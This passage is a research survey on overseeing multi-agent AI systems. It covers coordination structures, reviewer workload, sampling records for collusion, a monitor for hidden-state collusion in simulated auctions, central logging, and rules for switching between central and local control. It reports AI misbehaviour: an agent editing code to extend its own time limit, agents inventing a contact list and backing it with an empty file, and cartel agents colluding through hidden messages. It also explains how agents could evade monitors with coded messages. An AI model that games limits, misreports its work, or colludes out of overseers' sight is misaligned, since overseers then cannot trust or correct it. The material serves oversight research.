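A mixture does best in three rows, by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, even though it again has more chances to come first than either alternative. The peers do best in two rows and the orchestrator in one. Whether peers or an orchestrator should handle the pieces depends on the task, and there is little sign that mixing them helps.

All of these teams also have a central coordinator program that divides the task and combines the agents' work. The findings therefore support central planning followed by work that peers can do on their own. They provide little evidence about agents that have to divide a task among themselves.

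### Letting agents choose their own tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested that case with teams of one to five agents. Each team had to write twenty small functions for a software project. In some runs, a program assigned the functions in advance, and in others the agents claimed them as they worked.

Even perfect coordination can speed up only the work that agents can do at the same time. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of a job can run in parallel, s agents finish it at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one agent. Five agents can be up to 3.6 times as fast if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2.

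Across all runs, teams with assigned tasks were typically 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while teams that chose their own tasks were slower than one agent, at 0.88 times its speed. The teams that chose their own tasks also typically failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Their agents edited the same file simultaneously, rewrote each other's finished work, or started on functions that depended on others nobody had written yet. In one run, three agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimal places while another planned to round to two. A task board that accepts only one claim per function would have prevented the duplicate claims.

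Slow members delayed self-organised teams less, because a fast agent could pick up unfinished work. These teams typically waited 1.42 seconds for the slowest agent in a round, compared with 2.64 seconds for teams with assigned tasks.

Central assignment didn't make every team worthwhile. When most functions had to be written in sequence, teams with assigned tasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. Some idle agents kept sending messages to say they had nothing to do or to congratulate the agent that was still working.

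The comparison is biased in both directions. Mieczkowski and colleagues told the program that assigned the tasks exactly which functions depended on which, which favours central assignment, because an orchestrator would have to use tokens to work this out. They also repeated 91 runs in which self-organised teams ran out of time and left out those that still failed after two more attempts, which makes the self-organised teams look better than they were.

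### Agents that see only their neighbours

In those experiments, every agent could see the full task list. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) instead used a network in which each agent knows only its own tools and its immediate neighbours. One agent receives a task, such as passing a piece of text through three particular tools and combining the results. Only a tool's owner can run it, so the agent has to find the owners by asking its neighbours, who can ask theirs.

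Agents that decided each step from what they could see at that moment completed 5.2% of the tasks. Telling them to ask for help and pass requests on raised this only to 7.8%. When every agent forwarded every request to all its neighbours, the success rate rose to 40.6%, but the agents sent many unnecessary messages. Cheng and colleagues' own method had the highest success rate, 53.7%, with fewer unnecessary messages. In this method, agents first exchange information with their neighbours about who can reach which tools, and then learn from experience where to send requests.

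The first agent sometimes received the exact route to every tool it needed. This raised success only to 33.6%, because the agents along the way didn't have the route and made their own decisions. Briefing only one member of a group may therefore help a centre less than expected.

When one agent in the network deliberately sent requests in the least promising direction, success under the best method fell from 53.7% to 22.5%. With three such agents, it fell to 3.2%. Cheng and colleagues say that a central registry of all tools would do better than any of these methods, but they give no score for one, so their results don't show how much better.

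### When the team grows

An orchestrator has to read every worker's reports, which becomes harder as the team grows. *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared an orchestrated team with a peer network in a simulated search for shipwreck survivors. The peers earned 5.4% more reward than the orchestrated team when there were 5 drones, 53.0% more with 25, and 59.5% more with 50. In the harshest test, where drones failed permanently during the search, the peers kept 73.6% of their normal reward and the orchestrated team kept 38.8%.

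Tambwekar and colleagues work for Distyl AI and were testing their own method, so other groups should repeat the comparison. The method still relies on a central program. Before each move, the program compares what all the drones have seen, plan to do and need to know, and decides which of them should exchange messages. The drones make their own decisions, but the program has to be in contact with all of them, so a group underground or under jamming couldn't use the method as it stands.

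One peer method, in which every drone wrote to and read from a shared record, did worse than the orchestrated team as the number of drones grew. With 50 drones, each has to find the entries relevant to it among those of 49 others, so a shared record can overload every agent the way reports overload an orchestrator.

### Choosing a structure

A designer should try a single agent first, since it often does as well as a team and costs less. If the work divides into separate parts, central assignment prevents agents from duplicating or overwriting each other's work. Leaving decisions to the agents themselves makes more sense as the team grows or its members become more likely to fail.

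These experiments can't show how much oversight a team needs, partly because an orchestrator both assigns work and checks it, and either could be the reason an orchestrated team does well. Mieczkowski and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. Their program assigned tasks but didn't check the work, so the advantage of their centrally organised teams came from coordination alone.

Their agents also reported their own progress, and the researchers counted a run as successful once the agents had marked all twenty functions as done. An agent could have marked a broken function as done without affecting that score. Checking the answers would catch this, but not an agent that reads private files on the way to a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues included misbehaving agents, but they measured how many tasks the network still completed, not whether the other agents could tell which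 agents were misrouting requests.

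## What an overseer can see of many agents

A person can pay close attention to only a few agents at once. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many, based on how long each robot can work alone and how much help it needs when it can't.

### How many agents one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time a robot keeps making acceptable progress after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the operator then spends getting it going again. The number of robots one person can run, called the fan-out, is

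fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Suppose a robot can explore alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of instructions. It takes up 10 of every 100 seconds of an operator's time, so one operator can run ten such robots (a fan-out of 10). Cutting the instructions to 5 seconds raises the fan-out to 19, and so does doubling the time the robot can work alone (its neglect time) to 180 seconds.

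In the formula, interaction effort is fixed, but in practice it grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides it into four parts: noticing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If each extra robot adds half a second to every interaction, the operator in the example can run seven robots instead of ten.

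Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots in random places and timed how long the robots made progress. These times were too high, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it with a distant goal. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users gained little from having more than about eight robots, though other tasks show no such limit.

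Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the formula assumes an operator who deals with one robot after another and never gets a false alarm, whereas real robots may call for help at the same time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with single robots that ten of them would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait. At 30.8%, each robot needs help about 3% of the time, and if those times are independent, two or more robots will need help at once about 4% of the time. If a power cut stops all ten and each needs 40 seconds of help, the last one waits six minutes for help to begin.

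Fan-out measures how much work gets done, so it is a poor guide to oversight. Neglect time ends when an agent stops making progress, so an agent that makes rapid progress by breaking a rule seems to need no attention. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an example from the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. For oversight, neglect time should end before an agent can do something irreversible, even if the agent is working well.

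### More alerts than anyone can read

Software can watch every agent and alert a person when something looks wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, and the software flags 1% of harmless actions. Nearly all of the 100,000 actions are harmless, so reviewers get about 1,000 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, the full working day of more than ten people.

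If ten of the day's actions are harmful and the monitor catches nine of them, the reviewers have to find nine real alerts among 1,009. A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Time to review them | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 hours | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50 minutes | 1 in 2 |

The table assumes that the monitor catches nine harmful actions at every rate. In practice, making a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more harmful actions too.

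Reviewers who see a hundred false alerts for every real one may start to dismiss them without reading. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load. When alerts exceed the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Fixed rules can handle minor actions that are easy to reverse. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known failures among the alerts to see how many the reviewers catch. This takes a fair number of planted failures, because a team that catches all 20 of them could still be missing up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

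Passi and Singh, who studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that agents which almost always work correctly can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

Asking a person to approve actions beforehand creates a similar queue. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how a job shared by five agents can produce five approval requests, while no screen shows the whole chain of actions. An attacker could send a dangerous request when reviewers are busiest, or on a Friday evening if the system automatically approves requests left unanswered for two hours. Systems should therefore reject unanswered requests. Nguyen and colleagues compiled these threats with help from an AI model and an expert reviewer, and have not measured how often the threats occur.

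### Conduct that shows only across agents

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments over $10,000, and ten agents each pay the same supplier $2,000. Each payment follows the rule, but together they total $20,000. The agents may have planned this, or each may have ordered the same part without knowing about the others. A reviewer who reads only one agent's records can't tell that anything is wrong.

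Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Private information can leak the same way. If one agent reveals a customer's town, another their employer and a third their date of birth, anyone who collects all three can identify the customer.

Spot checks are much weaker when a reviewer can detect a joint act only by comparing agents' records. Suppose ten agents in a large group take part in such an act, and a reviewer reads the records of a random 10% of all agents. The reviewer misses all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so if any one record revealed the act, the chance of catching it would be 65%. If the reviewer has to compare two of the ten records, the chance falls to 26%, because there is also a 39% chance (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹) of reading only one.

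| Share of agents the reviewer reads | One record is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that one person reads the whole sample and recognises the connection. A 10% sample of 1,000 agents contains 4,950 pairs of records to compare. If ten reviewers divide the sample and don't compare notes, the chance that at least one of them gets two of the relevant records falls from 26% to about 4%.

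Reviewers can instead choose 10% of the jobs at random and read the records of every agent that worked on each. If the joint act falls within a single job, they have a 10% chance of seeing all of it, however many records they need to compare. This is worse than sampling individual records at random when two records are enough, but better when reviewers need three or more. The method doesn't work for agents that coordinate secretly across jobs, because nobody knows in advance which records belong together.

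An overseer can use software to compare all the agents' records at once. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives examples from human markets. Electricity regulators check whether bids are unusually close together or whether several producers hold back supply at the same time. Other checks screen for companies that take turns winning contracts. A suspicious pattern leads to a closer investigation but doesn't count as proof.

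Such patterns are even weaker evidence of collusion among AI agents, because two copies of one model may bid alike without any contact, simply because they reason alike. To find out whether they are colluding, an overseer can block the suspected communication channel and see whether their bids change.

### Hidden messages in an auction

Language-model agents can send each other hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes before it produces a word. This is faster than writing text, but the messages don't appear in a transcript. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect agents that used hidden states to rig simulated auctions.

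In each auction, agents bid for an item and the highest bid won. Some agents belonged to a cartel and had instructions to keep bids low. One cartel member sent another a hidden state that Kaur and colleagues had designed to make the lowest bid more likely. In comparison runs, the member sent an ordinary message or nothing.

The monitor had access to the models' internals. It could read the hidden states and compare the receiver's choices with and without them. It made three checks, in this order:

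1. It measured how much the message differed from ordinary messages about the same kind of task.
2. It measured how much the message changed the receiver's bids, especially downwards, compared with a matching run without it.
3. It broke the message down into simpler features and looked for ones that were rare or absent in ordinary messages.

Kaur and colleagues fitted the first and third checks to innocent messages only, so the monitor didn't need examples of collusion. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen case of collusion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one, a score called AUROC. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The average was 0.993 when sender and receiver were the same model, and 0.854 when they were different models and a program had to translate the hidden states. Both averages also include cases in which the agents colluded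 in plain text.

The monitor still scored at least 0.917 in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all running on the same small model. With 100 bidders, 20 of them in the cartel, it inspected only 20 messages, although there were 9,900 possible sender and receiver pairs. But it could inspect so few because Kaur and colleagues knew which agents were in the cartel and when they would communicate. An operator who didn't know this would have to inspect every hidden message.

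Most of the detection came from the second check. In the larger tests it separated guilty from innocent messages perfectly on its own, while the other two checks did no better than guessing in the smallest auctions. However, the second check needs a matching innocent run for comparison, which may not exist outside an experiment. There were also only two to twelve test groups for each size of auction.

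Kaur and colleagues set up the collusion themselves by supplying the code and telling the receiver to look for a strategic meaning in it. Their results don't show whether agents would invent such a code on their own, or whether the monitor would detect it if they did.

Access to the models also made it easier to stop the cartel. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the collusive hidden states and decisions with neutral ones, the share of low cartel bids fell by 47.3 percentage points. It fell by 29.5 points when they gave all agents a general instruction, and by 2.0 points when they instructed just the selected cartel members. An operator can't replace the hidden states of an agent that runs on another company's computers, so it may have to rely on instructions.

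### Complete logs that nobody can follow

An overseer may have every message in plain text and still not understand what a group of agents did. Reid and colleagues explain why in their August 2026 framework, which they wrote for an Australian government department but which doesn't commit the government to any policy. One agent's records may contain the plan, a second's the reason for changing it, and a third's the action that followed. A reviewer can understand each record separately but has to combine all three to work out what happened. The reasoning that agents write down may also differ from what determines their actions.

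One of the framework's examples comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the contacts, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

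In Claude Sonnet's records, this would look like ordinary file creation. A reviewer would also have to read o3's records to learn that the contacts never existed, and the other agents' records to see how the mistake spread. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, which would have made the empty file easier to recognise.

They also recommend a standard form for every handover between agents, with fields for the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. A program can use these forms to map who passed what to whom. Reviewers can test whether the logs are readable by trying to reconstruct a finished job from them. The operator then counts the handovers the reviewers missed and measures how long the reconstruction took.

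Oversight also requires the power to intervene, but Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the agents can do or what they are doing.

### Agents as witnesses

Agents that work together often see things a central overseer would miss, because they read the same files, receive each other's messages and know what the task requires. In the AI Village, any agent that opened the empty file could have reported it.

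*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied how agents warn one another. It starts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents shared techniques through channels they weren't supposed to use. Teams of three agents had to repair software with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and they weren't allowed to change the test. The agents could post to a shared message board, including to tell one another what not to do, and any agent could refer the problem to a person.

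When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually checked the code themselves before acting on it. Teams of three different models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13, Fisher's exact test). In the mixed teams, Sol often found the problem, and Fable more often warned the others and called for a person.

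How often agents called for a person depended heavily on their instructions. With the same tools, mixed teams called for one 15 times in seven runs under Zhang's own instructions, but only once under instructions that told them to stop if a test was faulty. In one set of runs, teams of three Sols made ten such calls, but all ten came from a single run and were about a broken editing tool. An overseer who only counts reports could easily mistake those ten calls for widespread misconduct.

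Zhang didn't plant a wrongdoer in any of these teams, so the results don't show whether agents would report a colleague that had already broken a rule. Suppose nine agents see a tenth break a rule, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If they are copies of one model and all react the same way, the chance is 20%. Copies of the wrongdoer may also see nothing wrong with what it did.

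Idowu and colleagues propose borrowing an incentive from competition law, under which the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. On an AI platform, the first agent to report a collusive scheme and hand over its records would keep its reward, and agents that reported later would get less. Platforms could also run separate agents whose only job is to expose collusion.

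These proposals may work less well on agents than on companies. Fines deter a company because it will still exist when they are due, but an operator can restart a punished agent under a new name. An agent rewarded for reporting conspiracies could also start one in order to report it. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly harsh penalties may also lead agents to avoid legitimate cooperation.

False reports are another problem. If each of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example wrongly accuses another once in every 500 actions, reviewers get 200 more false reports a day, which take nearly 17 hours to check. The number of false reports depends partly on how agents are rewarded for reporting. If an agent earns 10 points for a true report and loses nothing for a false one, it does best to report everyone. If it loses 5 points for a false report, reporting raises its expected score only when the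 accusation is more than one-third likely to be true, since 10p is larger than 5(1 − p) only when p is above 1/3. A higher penalty reduces false reports more, but it also discourages agents from reporting mere suspicions.

Agents shouldn't punish one another based on a report, because a dishonest agent could use false accusations to shut down honest ones. Reports should go to the centre through a private channel, so that the accused agent can't see them and prepare an answer. To settle a dispute between two agents, the centre needs a record that neither can change, such as a log kept by the payment system or the file server.

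### What central logs cost

An overseer who collects such records in one place can check accusations and find conduct that is visible only by comparing several agents' records. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own permanent identifier. Without one, nobody can tell from the records which of fifty identical copies sent a message.

The main objection to a central log is privacy. It may contain medical details from one agent's work and bank details from another's, and a single break-in could expose all of it. People inside the organisation could also read information they would not normally see.

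An operator can reduce this risk by collecting less data. Agents can work with placeholders instead of real names and account numbers, and a separate program can fill in the real values at the last step. If every agent uses the same placeholder for the same account, the centre can see that ten agents paid one supplier without learning its account number. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But an investigator who finds something suspicious must then go back to the original records, which the agents or their owners may have deleted.

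A central log can also fail. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, a group that takes 100,000 actions a day will leave about 1,000 of them unrecorded. A second copy on another machine reduces such gaps, but not if both copies depend on the same network or administrator's password. An intruder with that password could delete the evidence from both. The operator can give the second copy to a different team and block changes to existing entries. While the log is down, agents should postpone anything irreversible.

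Logging can also give agents a reason to hide what they do. Agents can learn to evade monitors, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents may begin to send coded messages if the monitor's rules conflict with their goals. A program that rewords every message before delivery removes many but not all hidden signals, and it may also change details that the receiver needs.

Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep the content of agents' messages and the monitor's scores out of training. An agent penalized whenever the monitor flags a message can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing messages that hide its misbehavior. But developers can create the same pressure without using the scores in training. If they repeatedly discard versions of an agent that set off alerts, the versions they keep will include those best at hiding misbehavior.

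## When to release central control and when to take it back

A centre can let agents coordinate themselves during a mission and take back control later. Warehouse robots might follow a central plan until a blocked aisle overwhelms the planner, clear the jam among themselves, and then return to the plan. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026), an October preprint, proposes a rule for when to switch. In biology, a facultative behaviour is one that an animal uses only when conditions favour it.

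### The switching rule

The rule compares the costs of central and local control separately for each region, which can be a single agent or an area containing many. The cost of central control is its normal running cost plus penalties for whatever makes it harder in that region, which may be a shortage of computing power or bandwidth, a threat such as an enemy who can locate transmitters, or a broken link. The cost of local control is the inefficiency of planning with local information, plus the expected cost of merging the agents' records and beliefs afterwards (reconciliation) and the cost of any link kept open to check whether it is time to return to central control.

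A region under central control switches to local control when

central cost > local cost + margin

and switches back when

local cost > central cost + margin

Suppose central control normally costs 10 points, local control costs 16, and both margins are 2. An enemy then starts jamming the radio, and the jamming later weakens:

| Jamming penalty | Central cost | Local cost | What the region does |
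|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | Stays under central control |
| 9 | 19 | 16 | Switches to local control |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | Stays local |
| 3 | 13 | 16 | Returns to central control |

The region leaves central control when the penalty rises above 8 and returns when it falls below 4. Between 4 and 8, it keeps whichever kind of control it has. With a single threshold of 6, jamming that moved the penalty between 5 and 7 would make the region switch back and forth constantly. Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The drawback is that a region can stay under the higher-cost kind of control for a while. At a penalty of 7.9, for example, it stays under central control at a cost of 17.9, although local control would cost 16.

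### Reconciliation that agents already owe

Reconciliation should count differently when deciding whether to release a region and when to take it back. Suppose the local loss of 16 points consists of 12 points a minute from inefficiency and a one-time loss of 4 from reconciliation. Before releasing the region, the centre should count the full 4, because it can avoid that loss by keeping control. Once the agents have been working alone, they will lose the 4 points whether they return now or in an hour, so reconciliation should affect the timing only by the amount its loss grows while they wait.

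Zhou and Hunt's formula instead counts the whole amount as a cost of staying local. They also point out that the amount grows with time, since the agents' maps and position estimates drift apart. Suppose it grows by 0.5 points a minute while the jamming penalty stays at 9. After ten minutes, the amount reaches 9 points and the local cost is 21. Soon afterward, the local cost exceeds the central cost of 19 by more than the margin, so the region returns to central control even though the jamming that made it leave hasn't changed. Once the agents have reconciled their records, the expected cost drops back to 4 and the region leaves again. It would repeat this cycle about every ten minutes, despite the margins.

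If only the growth counts, the region loses 12.5 points in another minute of local control and 19 in a minute of central control, so it stays local. At a penalty of 3, it would still lose more under central control (13 points), so the return to central control in the table would be slightly too early. With a margin of 2, the region should wait until the penalty falls below 0.5.

The amount of reconciliation work already built up matters if the mission may end before the region returns to central control, because the agents might then never have to do it. But that is a reason to stay under local control for longer, whereas the formula makes the region return sooner. The agents should also hesitate to return if the jamming is likely to resume, since they would have to reconcile twice. Zhou and Hunt recognise part of this problem when they warn that the reconciliation work from returning too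 early can outweigh the gains from central planning.

Whether to release control also depends on how long the trouble will last. At a penalty of 9, local control saves 6.5 points a minute and recovers the initial 4 points in less than a minute. At a penalty of 3, it saves 0.5 points a minute and takes eight minutes to recover the 4 points.

### Putting different dangers on one scale

The rule works only if a designer can express every penalty in the same points. This is fairly easy for computing time. If ten robots stand idle while the planner works, and the penalty is 0.5 points per robot per minute, the penalty for a one-minute delay is 5 points.

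The expected penalty from detection is its probability times the damage it would do, as for a single message. If detection would do 500 points of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each minute, the penalty is 5 points a minute. But few people could estimate that chance precisely. If it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, the penalty could be anywhere from 1 to 25 points a minute, a range that could justify either kind of control.

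The designer may find it easier to work backwards from the decision. In the table's example, the region leaves central control when the penalty is above 8, which corresponds to a detection chance above 1.6% a minute. It returns when the chance falls below 0.8% a minute. The designer can then ask people who know the enemy's equipment whether the chance is above or below those figures.

A legal ban should override the comparison of savings and penalties. Zhou and Hunt include rules against using certain radio frequencies among the possible penalties, but with any finite penalty, a large enough saving would justify breaking the law. Designers also have to avoid counting the same harm twice, since jamming can both use up bandwidth and break links. Zhou and Hunt describe the choice of weights as an open problem.

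The formula has no separate term for the loss of oversight. If the centre won't be able to stop the agents after releasing them, a designer could add a penalty for local control. In the example, a 5-point penalty would keep the region under central control until the jamming penalty exceeded 13.

### Who can order the return

While the centre controls a region, it can compare the costs and order the release. Whether it can also order the return depends on why it gave up control:

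| Reason for the release | Example | Who can order the return |
|---|---|---|
| The centre lacks a resource | A planner can't keep up with a traffic jam in a warehouse | The centre, through a link that still works |
| The link is broken | Robots have driven behind a hill | The agents, when they find a connection |
| Contact is dangerous | An enemy is searching for radio signals | The agents, when their sensors show that the threat has passed |
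| Someone may have taken over the centre | Agents receive suspicious orders | The agents, after the centre has re-established trust |

If the centre lacks only computing time, it can give up coordination authority but keep much of its oversight, because it can still receive reports and send a stop order. In the other cases, the agents need a test they can run themselves. They can't calculate the burden central control would put on the whole group, so Zhou and Hunt suggest a threshold for one signal they can observe, such as how busy the radio channel is. The agents in the region then agree on the result before they return to central control, so that one faulty sensor can't bring them all back.

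Agents that return to central control as soon as the radio works again can do so too early. The planner may still be overloaded, or an enemy may have stopped jamming to tempt the agents into transmitting. Sometimes the agents have to restore the link themselves. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) describes robots that form a relay chain to a base station. If a closed door or a new obstacle splits the chain, the robots in each group work out where to move to reconnect it, provided a solution exists.

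A centre that agents distrust can't regain control just by sending an order, because an attacker could send the same one. The agents need proof that the attacker is gone, such as a message signed with a backup key that was never stored on the centre's computers. Zhou and Hunt call this a difficult problem and don't offer a method.

They also claim that the centre always directs the release, but this doesn't fit all of their own cases. An attacker who has taken over the centre is unlikely to tell the agents to stop obeying it, and robots that drive behind a hill may lose contact before a release order arrives. Agents therefore need their own test for when to leave central control, as well as for when to return to it. Such a test puts oversight at risk, because agents may reject a legitimate centre. If 50 agents each receive 20 genuine orders a day and wrongly reject one in 1,000, the group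 will reject about one genuine order a day.

### When only some agents have switched

A release order may not reach every agent. If each of 20 robots independently has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that they all do is only 36%. Suppose the central plan prevents collisions by having one robot cross a junction at 12:00:05 and another at 12:00:10. If the second robot switches to local control, it may cross early, while the first is still relying on the timetable. Zhou and Hunt call the period when only some robots have switched a "window of vulnerability" and say that nobody yet knows how to limit it in general.

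Sending the order three times, with a set time for the switch, raises the chance that all 20 robots receive it to 99.75% if the losses are independent. No number of messages can make it certain, as the two generals problem shows. Robots should therefore use their own sensors to avoid collisions under both kinds of control, and slow down around the time of a switch. If one aisle is under local control while the rest of the warehouse follows the central plan, robots at the border have the same problem as long as this arrangement lasts.

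### The simulation

Zhou and Hunt simulated only one reason for switching, a planner that runs out of time. Their task comes from *Multi-Agent Cooperative Transportation* (Zhou, Bode and Hunt, 2026), in which robots move items that need between one and four robots each. The planner must choose the teams as well as their routes. The places in a four-robot team can be filled in 120 ways with 5 robots and in 116,280 ways with 20. In tests of the optimal planner, the search typically took about 9.5 times as many steps to assign tasks as to resolve collisions.

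The simulated group has three modes:

1. An optimal central planner finds the best teams and routes.
2. A faster central planner assigns one task at a time, starting with the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that this gives better plans than starting with the easiest, probably because it forms the large teams before the robots scatter.
3. The robots coordinate locally, without a central planner.

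Tasks arrive in batches. The group moves to the next mode when the planner exceeds its time limit on several batches in a row, and moves back after several successes. When the workload rose and fell, the group changed modes without switching rapidly back and forth. In another experiment, Zhou and Hunt increased the number of robots. The group switched from the optimal planner to a faster, rougher one when the optimal planner finished fewer than 80% of batches in time, and gave up central planning when the faster planner finished fewer than 50% in time. They set the second threshold lower because giving up central planning is more disruptive than using a rougher plan.

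The experiment used no physical robots, and the simulation didn't model robot movement. The program drew planning times and costs at random from distributions based on earlier benchmark runs, then applied the switching rule to them. The results therefore can't show what happens when half the robots have switched, or how much effort reconciliation takes.

The figures for the local mode also came from a central planner. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, this planner compares all the robots, assigns a team to the easiest task, and reserves the team's route before turning to the next task. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about robots that coordinate by themselves. It supports the more modest conclusion that a centre short of computing time should try a rougher central plan before it gives up control.

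### When the centre doesn't answer

Agents may also hand individual decisions to a person and take them back, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each user had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings and volunteer the user for presentations.

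In an early version, Friday sometimes asked its user for a decision and waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let Friday decide by itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of steps in advance. It should consider how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely the person is to reply, and what waiting costs the team. It can also change the schedule to give the person more time. Suppose a user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 2, and each minute of waiting costs 1. The user has a 50% chance of replying within five minutes, and those replies take two minutes on average. Postponing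 the meeting costs 1 point and removes the cost of waiting:

| What the agent does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decides at once | 2 |
| Asks, then decides after five minutes without a reply | 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 2.5 |
| Postpones the meeting, asks, then decides after five minutes without a reply | 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 5 |

A robot that needs permission to move some rubble could do something similar by searching another room while it waits.

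### Building a hierarchy from below

Zhou and Hunt start with a centre that gives up control, whereas Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, start with independent robots that create a temporary centre. Each robot begins as the "brain", or leader, of a group of one. When two groups meet, their brains compare a measure such as group size, and the brain of the lower-ranking group becomes a subordinate in the other.

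Each robot reports what it senses to the robot above it and receives instructions from that robot. This lets the robot at the top, called the brain, direct the whole group even though robots communicate only with their neighbours. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over. A brain can also split its group. In a search-and-rescue test, some robots waited while others looked for a missing robot and led it back.

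Zhu and colleagues tested the method with up to 12 real robots, a mixture of drones and small ground robots. The robots attempted five kinds of mission at least five times each and succeeded every time. In simulations, groups of up to 125 robots always formed the planned hierarchy in time. About 5% of runs failed with more than 125 but fewer than 220 robots, and about 20% failed with 220 to 250. When 65 simulated robots lost all communication for 30 seconds, they rebuilt the hierarchy and never left more than three robots behind.

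The ground robots depended on the drones to see, so when a drone failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the group. The fault tests covered broken robots and lost signals, but not a captured robot that exaggerates the size of its group and so might become the brain.

A person can oversee a swarm through its brain only if they can reach the brain. According to *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), the brain can estimate the whole swarm's state with a delay, in steps, of at most one more than the number of links between it and the farthest robot. *Auto-HSI* (2026) suggests that an operator could direct such a swarm by standing near any of its robots, but this is still future work. The operator would also need reports on robots that are out of sight.

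In *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024) tested how much performance robots lose without central direction. Ground robots had to visit every part of a four-by-four-metre arena under five arrangements, ranging from random movement to a fixed central plan. The more central arrangements covered the arena much faster and more completely. When up to 75% of the ground robots failed, the less central arrangements lost less performance, but only enough to match the more central ones. The researchers left failures of the supervising drones to future work, so their results don't show how well the central arrangements would handle losing them.

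Robots can also create a centre too early. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, simulated 25 agents that had to find and observe events in a square area. The median wait for an event was 42.1 seconds when the agents had no leaders, 34.0 seconds when they readily formed groups around local leaders, and 26.4 seconds when they worked independently until they saw enough events in one place to justify a group. Leaders that formed too early often settled in poor locations and recruited other agents there. But when agents required too many events before forming a group, they rarely formed one and lost the benefit of coordination.

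Leaders also reduced the operator's workload because each sent one combined report for its group. The operator received 9.9 messages a second without leaders and 3.9 when agents formed a group after seeing three events.

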